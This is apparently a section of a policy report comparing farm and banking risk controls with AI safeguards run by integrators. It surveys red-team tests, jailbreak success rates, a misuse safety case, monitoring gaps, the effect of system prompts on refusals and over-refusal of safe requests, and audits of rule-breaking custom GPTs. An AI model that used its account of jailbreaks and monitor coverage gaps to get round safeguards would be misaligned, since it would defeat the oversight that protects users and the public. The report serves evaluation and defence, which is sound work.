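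### How insects became resistant

Companies began selling the first Bt corn targeting western corn rootworm in 2003, and in 2009 researchers in Iowa confirmed resistance in fields with heavy root damage. Gassmann's *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* (2021) reported that some populations had become resistant to every Bt toxin then sold against the pest. A later analysis of 12 years of field trials in 10 states found that resistance was still increasing (Iowa State University, *Too much of a good thing*). Beckwith's *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt* reported that overuse of this corn has cost US farmers an estimated $1.6 billion.

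Missing refuges probably contributed to resistance, but Gassmann described several other causes. None of the toxins was strong enough to kill nearly all insects carrying a single resistance gene. Most adult beetles move only about 40 meters a day, so those from a separate refuge often did not reach the survivors in the Bt field. Many farmers also planted the same kind of Bt corn in the same field year after year. Perfect compliance might therefore have delayed resistance without preventing it. The refuge had problems with both efficacy and fidelity, but compliance surveys could detect only the fidelity problem.

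The companies' monitoring also failed to find resistance early. They did not report the Iowa case, and the EPA Office of Inspector General was told that they denied the researcher's findings. The company concerned objected to preparing a response plan because it disputed that resistance had occurred, and the growing season was over by the time it conceded. EPA later noted that academic researchers, rather than company monitoring, had identified all but one of the reported cases of resistance among caterpillar pests in the United States. Each company also set its own threshold for how much crop damage would trigger an investigation, and did not share it with EPA.

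### Mixing the refuge into the bag

Seed companies can remove the farmer's choice about whether to plant a refuge by mixing ordinary seed with Bt seed in the same bag. This resembles training refusals into an AI model.

But mixing the seed for convenience can make the refuge less effective. In a mixed field, pollen from Bt plants fertilizes most of the ordinary ones, so many of their kernels also contain toxin. In one experiment cited by EPA, 87% of refuge kernels were contaminated when 5% of the seed was ordinary. On such kernels, about 9% to 10% of susceptible caterpillars survived to adulthood, compared with 42% to 50% of those carrying one resistance gene. On pure refuge ears, 62% to 74% survived regardless of their genes. For pests that feed on the ears, the mixture therefore favors the resistant insects that the refuge is supposed to dilute.

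For this reason, southern farmers who use mixed seed must still plant a separate refuge. Whether that is the best policy depends on how many of them comply. EPA cited a modeling study suggesting that mixed seed could work at least as well as separate refuges once the model accounted for farmers who ignore the rules.

### The dicamba label and the 2020 ruling

Dicamba kills broadleaf weeds, but it can drift onto neighboring fields as droplets or vapor. Farmers mostly used it before their crops came up until Monsanto developed soybeans and cotton that could survive it. In 2016 the EPA approved new, less volatile versions for spraying over these crops. The agency expected the label restrictions to "eliminate any offsite exposures."

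By the end of the 2017 season, state agencies were investigating 2,708 complaints about dicamba. University scientists estimated that the herbicide had damaged about 3.6 million acres of soybeans, or 4% of the US crop. EPA tightened the label for the 2018 season and again in October 2018, when it extended the approvals for two years.

Farm and environmental groups challenged the extension, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned it in June 2020 in *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. Writing for the court, Judge Fletcher (2020) held that EPA had underestimated three risks and ignored three others. One ignored risk was that people would not follow the label, which evidence showed was "difficult if not impossible to follow for even conscientious users."

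The label was 40 pages long. Among other things, it prohibited spraying when the wind was below 3 or above 10 miles an hour, during temperature inversions, near sunrise or sunset, and when rain heavy enough to cause runoff was expected within 24 hours. Two Purdue University specialists calculated that an earlier version had allowed only 47 hours of legal spraying at one Indiana location in June 2018, with eight hours or more on only two days.

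Compliance was impossible for some fields. A Kentucky farmer pointed out to EPA that his field had sensitive crops on every side. To comply, he needed a wind of at least 3 miles an hour that did not blow toward any of them.

Applicators' reports were more reassuring. When an Illinois trade association asked its members whether their operators had been able to follow the label effectively in 2018, about 66% said yes and another 28% said most of the time. Yet complaints of dicamba damage in Illinois rose from 245 to 330 that year. Some of the damage may have come from legal spraying, since dicamba can turn to vapor days after it is applied, but either way the survey was a poor guide to whether the label prevented harm.

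States that added simpler rules had better results:

| State | Extra rules for 2018 | Complaints in 2017 | Complaints in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | No spraying after June 20, or on days above 85°F | 250 | 29 |
| Arkansas | No spraying from April 16 to October 31 | 986 | 200 |
| Illinois | None | 245 | 330 |

An inspector can check a calendar date much more easily than the past wind speed in a field. The cutoffs also reduced how much dicamba people could spray during the growing season, so better compliance may not explain the whole decline. Complaints are also an imperfect count of damage. An Indiana official estimated that only one in ten affected farmers filed one.

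Monsanto nevertheless evaluated 450 telephone reports from 2018 and concluded that vapor from its herbicide had caused "few if any" of the incidents. It suggested that older herbicides on nearby cornfields were responsible, but Fletcher found no indication that the company had asked the corn growers what they had sprayed.

The ruling did not establish how many applicators broke the rules, and the court also relied on other errors by EPA. The narrower lesson for distributed risk controls is that a regulator that counts on instructions to make a product safe has to consider evidence that people cannot or will not follow them.

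### Dicamba after the ruling

EPA approved the use again on October 27, 2020, less than five months after the ruling. In *CBD v. EPA dicamba Amended Complaint 5.3.21* (2021), the challengers accused the agency of trying to "paper over" the problems the court had found. In February 2024 a federal court in Arizona overturned the new approvals, mainly because EPA had not given the public the required notice and opportunity to comment. In its order, *Center for Biological Diversity et al v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, the court cited the Ninth Circuit's finding on the "near impossibility" of following the label on working farms.

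EPA allowed farmers to use existing stocks that season and proposed a third round of approvals in July 2025. In February 2026 it approved the use for two growing seasons, with new limits on the amount applied and on spraying in hot weather. The main safeguard is still a label that thousands of applicators must follow.

### Banks and their fintech partners

A customer may open an account in a fintech's app while a bank holds the money. The fintech often collects the customer's identity documents and sees suspicious behavior first, much as an AI integrator knows its users better than the model provider does.

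The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* in 2023. Under this guidance, a bank remains responsible for operating safely and legally when it hands work to another company. It should investigate a partner before signing, negotiate access to information and audit rights, monitor the partner's performance, and plan for ending the relationship. The bank should do more where the risk is greater, which can include testing the partner's controls directly. The guidance does not have the force of law, but examiners can act against unsafe practices under their existing powers.

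The OCC had already done so with Blue Ridge Bank in Virginia. An August 2022 agreement required the bank to set up a program to assess and manage the risks of its fintech partners, including money laundering. The bank also had to review past activity for suspicious transactions it should have reported, and it could not add a fintech partner unless the OCC had no objection. In January 2024, after finding that problems remained, the OCC issued a stricter order that also required the bank to hold more capital.

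In June 2024, the Federal Reserve ordered Evolve Bank & Trust to get approval before taking on new fintech partners. Its examiners had found in 2023 that the bank lacked an effective system for managing the risks of such partnerships. As in the pesticide case, a partner's promise was not enough, and the bank had to show that it could supervise the partner itself.

Synapse, a company that connected fintech apps to Evolve and other banks, had filed for bankruptcy that April. Many customers lost access to their money because Synapse's records of who owned what did not match the banks' records. The bankruptcy trustee estimated that the banks held $65 million to $96 million less than customers were owed. The episode shows the danger of leaving essential records with a partner, which also applies to an AI provider that relies on integrators' logs. It does not show that examiners missed the shortfall,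 because the Federal Reserve stated that its order was independent of the bankruptcy.

Enforcement orders cannot show how common such failures are, because they describe banks where examiners found serious problems, and routine examination reports are confidential. Banking has no public measure of compliance comparable to the refuge surveys, despite the surveys' flaws.

### Who answered for failures, and who found them

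| | Corn refuges | Dicamba | Fintech partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered to the regulator | Seed company; farmers answered to the company by contract | Manufacturer for the approval; applicator for following the label | Bank |
| Who collected the data | Companies and a survey firm they paid | States, universities and manufacturers | Bank and its partners |
| Who checked on site | Company staff and seed dealers | State investigators, usually after complaints | Government examiners at the bank, and sometimes at its partners |
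| What followed failure | Warnings and, rarely, a one-season loss of access | Tighter labels, then court rulings and new approvals | Limits on new partners and higher capital requirements |

The weaknesses of sponsors' reports on drugs therefore also appear outside medicine. Seed companies also reported on customers they did not control, and a regulator accepted their figures without checking them. Government examiners regularly inspect banks, which are responsible for supervising their partners, and can restrict a bank's growth without shutting it down. EPA and FDA made little use of such intermediate penalties. The public record does not show whether banks' partners comply more often as a result, but a limit on new partners gives a bank a strong reason to fix its supervision.

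Outsiders were essential for detecting harm in both farming cases. University scientists documented most of the insect resistance and estimated the acreage that dicamba had damaged, while the companies disputed important findings. The scientists could do this because anyone who visits a damaged field can see the damage. Outside researchers usually cannot see an AI application's traffic unless the provider or the integrator gives them access.

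## Controlled tests of AI safeguards by model providers and institutes

Outside researchers rarely see an AI application's traffic, but they can run controlled tests in which they attack a safeguard themselves. Because they choose the harmful requests, they know how many there were and how many got through, which is an advantage over most of the evidence on drugs and pesticides.

The main limitation of controlled tests is their setting. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) pointed out that safety engineers traditionally assess a system where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather, which they called downstream safety. Work on advanced AI models is mostly upstream, meaning it examines the model apart from any one application. In comments to the US AI Safety Institute, the technology policy group CDT (2024) warned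 that a developer's risk assessments and guardrails may not apply to downstream applications.

### The UK institute's five steps

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models before and after release. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends five steps to developers:

1. **State the requirement.** The developer turns a rule for users into a claim about its safeguards. If the usage policy forbids cyberattacks, the safeguards must prevent people from using the model for them. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and the assumptions it is making.
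2. **Plan the safeguards.** System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the system at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can come from red-teaming (having people try to defeat the safeguards), from fixed sets of test requests, or from AI programs that search for weaknesses. Third parties should gather the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.
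4. **Plan to test again.** New ways around a safeguard can appear after release.
5. **Decide whether all this is enough.** The developer writes a justification, shows it to outsiders for criticism and, ideally, publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

A provider could apply these steps to a filter that integrators run. It would state in the first step that it assumes integrators switch the filter on, and support that assumption in the third. But the kinds of evidence the institute lists show whether a safeguard withstands attack, so a provider could collect all of them without learning how many integrators use the filter.

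### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

The fifth step is the hardest, because a refusal rate does not show how much harm to expect. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect the two. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of work toward the harm.

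The developer in the example first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. Members of a red team then try to get useful answers to these requests, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Each member's results form a curve relating hours spent to requests fulfilled.

Account bans need a separate test, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts would spend little time probing the other safeguards. In the main test, instead of banning red team members, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their totals. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

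To make the estimate cautious, the developer hires people who are better than novices at evading safeguards, pays them for success and gives them at least as much information as an attacker would have. These testers should not own shares in the company, since they might then prefer a result that allows the release.

An "uplift model" turns the hours into risk:

annual risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

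The average depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards lower it by making each attempt take longer. Without safeguards, a person who needs answers to *r* requests and makes *Q* a day finishes in *r/Q* days. If evading the safeguards takes another *E* days, the person reaches the same chance of success only after *r/Q + E* days, and by then many others would have given up. The assistant's uplift is the annual risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the annual risk with no assistant.

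In a hypothetical example, ten people a year make an attempt, and those who finish the work have a 10% chance of success. The safeguards add 60 days: 20 for getting past refusals and filters, and 40 for replacing banned accounts.

| Situation | Days to finish | Share of people who last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.40 |
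| Assistant with all safeguards | 90 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Assistant with safeguards but no bans | 50 | 20% | 0.20 |

With all the safeguards, the uplift is 0.03 successes a year (0.05 − 0.02). Without bans it is 0.18, six times as much. In the safety case, the developer checks identities and bans users itself, but when people use the model through an integrator's application, the integrator usually has to do both. A developer that counted those 40 days would then be relying on work it had not tested.

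### Three months until the danger point

The published safety case also simulates what would happen if the safeguards suddenly failed. Clymer and colleagues started attempts at random times and let each one progress slowly while the safeguards held. They then introduced a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards for any request. From that day, each attempt continued from the point it had reached, as fast as if there were no safeguards.

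With the example settings, the annualized risk took three months after the jailbreak appeared to cross the acceptable threshold, because people still needed time to finish a harmful task. The developer has committed to correcting any dangerous deployment within one month, which is fast enough according to the safety case. It would do this by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

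Clymer and colleagues acknowledged that the one-month figure is arbitrary and called the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters." The argument also fails for harms that take only days. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarizes the work and presents it as one possible path that developers would need to adapt.

For safeguards that integrators run, the one-month response is the most doubtful part. If the repair is a new version of a filter, the developer may finish it in a month, but integrators then have two months to install it before risk crosses the threshold. The developer could cut off slow integrators that use its API, but not those running downloaded weights.

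The safety case also depends on the safeguards staying in place, and its evidence for this is that nobody outside the developer seems both motivated and able to remove them. This is reasonable for the safeguards in the example, which are refusals and filters on the developer's own computers. But an integrator can switch off an optional filter, and it has a motive to do so whenever the filter blocks paying customers' innocent requests.

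### What recent tests examined

Providers publish many of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much the configuration matters. In one set of tests, OpenAI attacked the model alone, without the classifiers (programs that detect dangerous content) that it uses in production. These are the shares of attacks that each model refused:

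| Type of attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The improvement is real, but its size is hard to judge because OpenAI built the test from attacks designed to defeat its earlier models. An older model would do badly on this test even if it handled ordinary misuse fairly well. However, OpenAI generated half of the attacks with a program whose output it had not used in training, so Astra is less likely to have just learned to recognize the test.

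GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in another test. FAR.AI, a research organization, combined publicly available jailbreaks with a few of its own and tried about 1,500 combinations on four companies' models. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood them all. The testers found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the other two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and spent less than $300 in API fees on each.

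The same model refused 5.8% of attacks in one test and resisted every attack in another. The tests used different attacks, and FAR.AI left out those that adapt to the model's answers. FAR.AI also paid for API access, so OpenAI's classifiers were probably running. A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing both the attacks used and the configuration tested.

Test results also depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and a test that allowed only one attempt would show the safeguard succeeding about 93% of the time. In some of its tests, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

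Other tests in the system card covered the model together with OpenAI's safeguards. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found that this configuration refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of benign requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. This refusal rate of 82.9% is lower than Astra's scores on OpenAI's biology attacks even though more safeguards were active, probably because SecureBio used different requests and different criteria for what should be refused.

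OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks with automated attackers that could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The attackers found some new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), and OpenAI added mitigations. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The companies used a special testing API that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, information an ordinary customer would not see.

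Anthropic's published tests likewise evaluate the model together with the company's own classifiers. Anthropic reported that when the classifiers detect cybersecurity work, Fable 5 passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and so performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

| Test | Configuration |
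|---|---|
| OpenAI's fixed set of attacks | Model alone |
| SecureBio's biology requests | Model with OpenAI's safeguards |
| OpenAI's automated search | Model with OpenAI's safeguards, plus inside information |
| Four red-teaming companies | Testing API with OpenAI's safeguards and extra feedback |
| FAR.AI's combined jailbreaks | Apparently the ordinary paid APIs |
| Anthropic's cyber tests of Fable 5 | Model with Anthropic's classifiers |

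None of these tests examined an integrator's finished product.

### Where a provider's own safeguards depend on integrators

Even safeguards on the provider's computers can work differently across applications. OpenAI scans all conversations with Astra for biological and cyber misuse. It also has a separate monitor for unauthorized actions by the model itself, but that monitor's coverage depends on how the integrator connects.

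OpenAI runs this monitor on its Responses API but not on its Chat Completions API, because Chat Completions does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time. Some integrators send each Responses API request separately, with no link to earlier ones. The monitor can still raise alerts about these requests, but it can't reconstruct the whole conversation or pause it automatically. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that when the monitor can intervene, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may get to review a paused task and continue, whereas a task in the API stops.

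Bans also depend on integrators. An integrator can attach a "safety identifier" to its traffic so that OpenAI can act against one abusive user instead of the whole application. The identifier is optional, so coverage depends on the share of traffic that carries it, which red teaming cannot measure.

Access settings can change the results more than a new model does. In its default configuration, Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that involved creating a proof-of-concept exploit. With Daybreak Blue, a setting for approved cybersecurity defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI intended this, since defenders use such exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. But the safety of Daybreak Blue depends far more than that of the default configuration on who has access and what they do with it. OpenAI tells developers that their own review of an agent's actions is separate from its API safeguards, and that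 their systems should block those actions when the review is unavailable.

### How an integrator's instructions change refusals

Integrators also write the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every user's request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested how much these instructions matter. They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight types of instruction, such as to answer directly, to refuse harmful requests or to ask for clarification. Each type came in three levels of detail, with several wordings.

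A model's refusal rate can rise because the model has become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones or because it refuses more requests of every kind. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated these explanations with signal detection theory, which uses the share of unsafe requests refused (*H*) and the share of safe requests refused (*F*).

discrimination: *d′* = *z(H)* − *z(F)*

threshold for refusing: *c* = −½ [*z(H)* + *z(F)*]

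Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

The instructions mainly changed the refusal threshold, *c*. It averaged 0.553 with instructions to answer directly and 0.302 with instructions to refuse harmful requests, and it was higher with the instructions to answer directly in all 13 models. Changes in *d′* were smaller and less consistent. More detailed instructions made models refuse more often without reliably improving their judgment.

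For the instructions to answer directly, *d′* averaged 2.46. With the threshold of 0.553, this corresponds to a model that refuses about 75% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones. With the same *d′* and a threshold of 0.302, it would refuse about 82% and 6%. An ordinary instruction to be helpful could therefore raise the number of unsafe requests let through from 18 to 25 in 100, even when no one is trying to defeat the safeguard.

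These figures are less certain for the most advanced models. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave the ten open-weight models 850 requests for this analysis, but gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 because of the cost. The method also counts a harmless alternative, such as advice on staying safe, as a failure to refuse. Instructions that encourage such answers may therefore look worse than they are.

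*PsychoSafe* (2026) tested a system prompt written to improve refusals and found a similar trade-off. Refusals of unsafe requests rose from 59.0% to 78.5%, but refusals of safe ones also rose, from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the formulas above, the model became slightly better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones (*d′* rose from 1.34 to 1.50) and much more likely to refuse overall (*c* fell from 0.44 to −0.04).

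An integrator would consider this prompt a success if it watched only the unsafe requests, but might remove it after hearing from frustrated customers. In the same experiment, a version of the model with additional safety training refused only 3.6% to 9.2% of safe requests, whichever system prompt it had. Training can therefore make a model less sensitive to instructions, at least in how it treats safe requests. The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when integrators train a model further for other purposes, such as sales or coding, without checking how its refusals change.

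System prompts can help more in other situations. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined requests whose harm becomes apparent only when a model combines information from different parts of a long text. An instruction to consider the harm of the combined information substantially improved safety in all three models tested. Its effect on 100 sensitive but benign requests varied by model, so an integrator that copies the instruction would need to measure the side effects on its own model.

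Chat tests may also fail to predict what a model does with tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) ran agents through the same scenarios with neutral instructions, with extra safety instructions and with encouragement to use tools freely. It reported that safety in a model's text does not carry over to the actions it takes through tools. Integrators often decide which tools a model has, such as a customer database or a payment system, so a provider that tests only conversations would miss the risk those tools create.

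### Whether a model can be safe by itself

In March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a more fundamental objection to testing models. They argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about misuse cannot be answered until someone specifies where and how people will use the model.

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may look like any other message about a deadline, with a link to click. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Better refusal training does not solve this, because the attacker's request doesn't break any rule the model could apply.

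Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, and that red teams should concentrate on warning society about what attackers can now do. They thought outsiders should lead this work, because a developer has little reason to look for a misuse that it cannot prevent.

They allowed for exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also accepted that a company that hosts a model can monitor requests and suspend accounts. An analyst who can review hundreds of requests from one account has far more information than a model judging a single request.

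Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, so blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. The best argument for the provider's layers is that the model's refusals and the provider's classifiers protect every application on the API, including those whose integrators add no safeguards of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor's concession about monitoring supports this point, since providers also do the monitoring.

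How far each side is right depends on whether the harmful use is visible in the request. It often isn't for phishing, but more of it is for advanced cyberattacks, because the attacker needs the model to find a flaw and write the exploit. Even then, Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate security testing differs from an attack in who is doing the work and with what authorization. Until it can check that better, Anthropic aims to block both for Fable 5. It also blocks many lower-risk requests as a "safety margin."

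Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this trade-off. Without context, the provider has to refuse some innocent users to stop malicious ones. That may be worthwhile when the possible harm is severe, but it would be hard to justify for ordinary emails.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks also accounts for context. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works for, how easily they can use it and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that uncovered a famous software flaw before anyone knew of it would rate as serious. The same jailbreak, producing identical model behavior, would rate zero today because every scanner detects that flaw.

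Integrators often have some of the missing context. A company that runs an email service may see where a link leads, and a security firm knows which systems its client has authorized it to test. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore supports having safeguards at the integrator. It is also a reason why a provider's tests cannot replace tests of those safeguards.

### Efficacy, in the configuration tested

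These tests mainly measure efficacy, which is most of what one needs to know about refusals and classifiers that the provider applies to all API traffic. A test through the ordinary API also gives some evidence of fidelity, since it shows that the provider's layers were running at the time.

How well a safeguard works still depends on the system prompt, the tools and the access setting, so a single figure for a model describes only one configuration. Providers could repeat their tests with the kinds of instructions and tools that integrators commonly use. In 2024, CDT asked that red teams work in realistic deployment environments.

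When integrators must switch a filter on, even a thorough test of its efficacy gives only an upper limit on the share of attempts it stops in practice. Measuring the actual share requires evidence from deployed applications.

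## Surveys, audits and incidents involving deployed AI applications

Much less is known about what integrators do than about how models behave in tests. A few researchers have surveyed developers about their practices or tested finished chatbots and toys from the outside, and volunteers collect reports of incidents. Little of this evidence comes from integrators' logs or inspections, which would show most directly whether a safeguard was running.

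### What developers report about their own work

For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people who build software on existing AI models, surveyed 86 more, and compared their concerns with 874 reported incidents. They recruited most interviewees through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so the interviews probably reflect developers who download weights more than those who use an API. The study also treated safety broadly, counting biased training data and leaked customer records as well as misuse.

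The survey respondents considered almost everything important. On a five-point scale, average ratings ranged only from 4.21, for irresponsible or unintended use, to 4.56, for unsafe content in the data used to train a model further. Malicious use averaged 4.35. These ratings are too close together to show what a developer would do first when time is short.

The answers about practice are more informative. Respondents rated each step from 1 (they don't do it at all) to 4 (they treat it as a critical task):

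| Safety step | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Ensuring the quality of data | 3.25 |
| Following security practices | 3.24 |
| Working with other teams and experts | 3.09 |
| Testing the model's safety | 3.07 |
| Repeatedly refining the model and system | 3.04 |
| Building a set of safety tests | 3.01 |
| Keeping clear documentation | 2.93 |
| Collecting users' feedback on safety | 2.86 |

Developers gave testing lower priority when the concern was misuse (2.94) than when it was the model's own behavior (3.22), a statistically significant difference.

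The table omits two of the most important steps against misuse, filtering and monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. Gao and colleagues included a practice in the survey only if at least half of the 18 interviewees had mentioned it, and seven mentioned each of these. The study therefore gives no estimate of how many integrators run a filter, which is the first thing needed to work out coverage.

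The interviews also show that "testing" can mean different things. One developer picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe. Another had a system flag low-scoring answers for people to review. Both could have given the same rating in the survey. Eight interviewees relied on other companies, such as the model's developer, to have followed safe practices. This is risky if those companies assume that integrators will handle safety.

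Respondents agreed most strongly that lack of staff and poor safety documentation were obstacles, at 4.26 out of 5 each. Providers could improve much of this documentation themselves, since it comes with models and datasets. 79% of respondents also agreed that safety policies were hard to interpret. One interviewee's rules prohibited "untrusted" software libraries without specifying which ones those were.

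Fewer respondents (64%) agreed that safety measures hurt performance, and this obstacle had the lowest average score. That is mildly encouraging, because helping integrators who lack staff or clear instructions is easier than persuading those who expect safeguards to make their product worse.

These results are still self-reports. Dutch dermatologists greatly overestimated their compliance with the isotretinoin program, and developers could be making the same mistake. The interviewees may also have been unusually interested in safety, because Gao and colleagues contacted 667 Hugging Face users but interviewed only 13, then added five people they already knew.

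### What incident reports leave out

The 874 incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. Gao and colleagues assigned each incident to one or more types of failure. About half (50.3%) involved an unreliable model, such as a self-driving system that ran red lights, and 32.4% involved harmful, biased or inappropriate output. Unintended use or overreliance appeared in 30.9% and malicious use in 27.7%.

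Gao and colleagues concluded that developers pay too little attention to misuse. The survey only partly supports this, since respondents rated malicious use about as important as the other concerns. The respondents also may not have built the products involved in the incidents.

Malicious use was involved in 242 incidents, but nobody knows out of how many applications or conversations, so none of these percentages is a failure rate. Because the database relies on public submissions, it is also more likely to include a chatbot that insults a customer than a fraud that nobody traced to a chatbot. The FDA's adverse event reports have similar gaps, but the FDA could at least compare them with the number of prescriptions.

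Incident reports also often leave the cause unclear. If a chatbot tells a child how to light a match, the integrator may have had no filter (a coverage problem), set the filter too loosely (a fidelity problem), or run it correctly and had it miss the answer (an efficacy problem). Each problem needs a different fix, but a reporter who sees only the conversation cannot tell which one occurred.

### Three audits of one app store

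Outside audits avoid the problem of self-reporting. Several have examined the custom GPTs in OpenAI's GPT Store, which are versions of ChatGPT with added instructions, files or connections to other services. The people who build them are small-scale integrators. OpenAI hosts every custom GPT and reviews it before publication, so these applications should be easier for it to police than those that use its API.

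*GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched OpenAI's GPT Store every two weeks using 10,000 common English words and collected 755,297 GPTs between March and October 2024. An AI scoring system and human reviewers identified 2,051 of them (0.27%) that openly broke OpenAI's rules in their names, descriptions or suggested opening questions.

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested 782 GPTs that they found by searching for words such as "girlfriend," "hacking" and "homework." They sent each GPT five direct requests and had GPT-4o judge the answers. In this sample, 58.7% of the GPTs broke a rule at least once.

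In a third audit, *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) collected 6,233 medical GPTs in January 2026. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the store listings of 1,500 of them and classified 49.8% as violating OpenAI's policies.

The results differ so much mainly because the teams looked in different places and counted different things:

| | Shen and colleagues | Rodriguez and colleagues | Ogundoyin and colleagues |
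|---|---|---|---|
| GPTs examined | 755,297 from across the store | 782 on romance, cybersecurity and schoolwork | 1,500 medical |
| Evidence of a violation | Store listing | Answers to five requests | Store listing |
| Share with violations | 0.27% | 58.7% | 49.8% |

The lowest figure is probably an underestimate because it leaves out builders who hid their intentions. In a separate scan, Shen and colleagues found 446 GPTs that displayed web domains flagged as malicious, some of them posing as legitimate services such as trading platforms. They also cited an earlier manual review that found eight misused GPTs among 1,000, or 0.8%.

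The 58.7% depends heavily on which GPTs the search terms returned. Rodriguez and colleagues found violations in 98.0% of the romantic GPTs, about two thirds of the academic ones and 7.4% of the cybersecurity ones.

The medical figure depends on how one reads OpenAI's rules. Shen and colleagues left out health advice because the guidelines on it had become unclear and including it might have led to false positives, whereas Ogundoyin and colleagues counted it. Ogundoyin and colleagues also set their threshold with an algorithm that divides scores into two groups, which it would have done even if every GPT had complied. Human reviewers agreed with about 90% of the classifications, but they applied the same criteria.

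Popular GPTs also made up most of the medical sample. Two thirds came from the 1,000 medical GPTs with the most conversations, where the violation rate was 54.3%, compared with 48.0% in the middle group and 33.6% in the bottom group. If the rate for the other 5,233 medical GPTs is between the middle and bottom groups' rates, then between 37% and 49% of all the medical GPTs violated the rules as the researchers read them.

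A simpler check in the same study is more convincing because it requires little interpretation. Of 170 medical GPTs that could exchange data with outside services, only 73 had a privacy policy that a reader could open. The others had problems such as broken links, disabled services or no listed domain. OpenAI could check the links automatically.

User ratings are not much help in finding bad applications. About 91% of the medical GPTs had no ratings, and among the 1,000 most used, neither positive nor negative reviews had much relationship to the accuracy of the answers.

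Together, the audits are good evidence that rule-breaking applications can pass OpenAI's review and stay available, but they don't reliably show how common such applications are.

### Separating the builder from the model

When auditors test a finished application, they test the provider's model and the integrator's changes together. Rodriguez and colleagues tried to separate the two by sending the same requests to GPT-4 without any customization. They managed this for 688 of the GPTs:

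| | GPT-4 alone broke a rule | GPT-4 alone complied |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT broke a rule | 348 | 34 |
| Custom GPT complied | 14 | 292 |

The custom GPTs broke a rule in 382 cases (55.5%) and the plain model in 362 (52.6%), so customization made compliance slightly worse. In 34 cases only the custom GPT failed, and in 14 only the plain model did. Chance alone would produce an imbalance this large less than 1% of the time, but the net difference is only three percentage points. Without this comparison, an auditor might have blamed the builders for all 382 failures, including the 348 where the plain model also failed.

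Many of the shared failures involved schoolwork, such as writing an essay that a student could hand in. The provider prohibits applications from doing such work, but its own model readily does it, so developers have to add a safeguard to comply. Rodriguez and colleagues pointed out that this makes compliance difficult even for developers who want to follow the rules.

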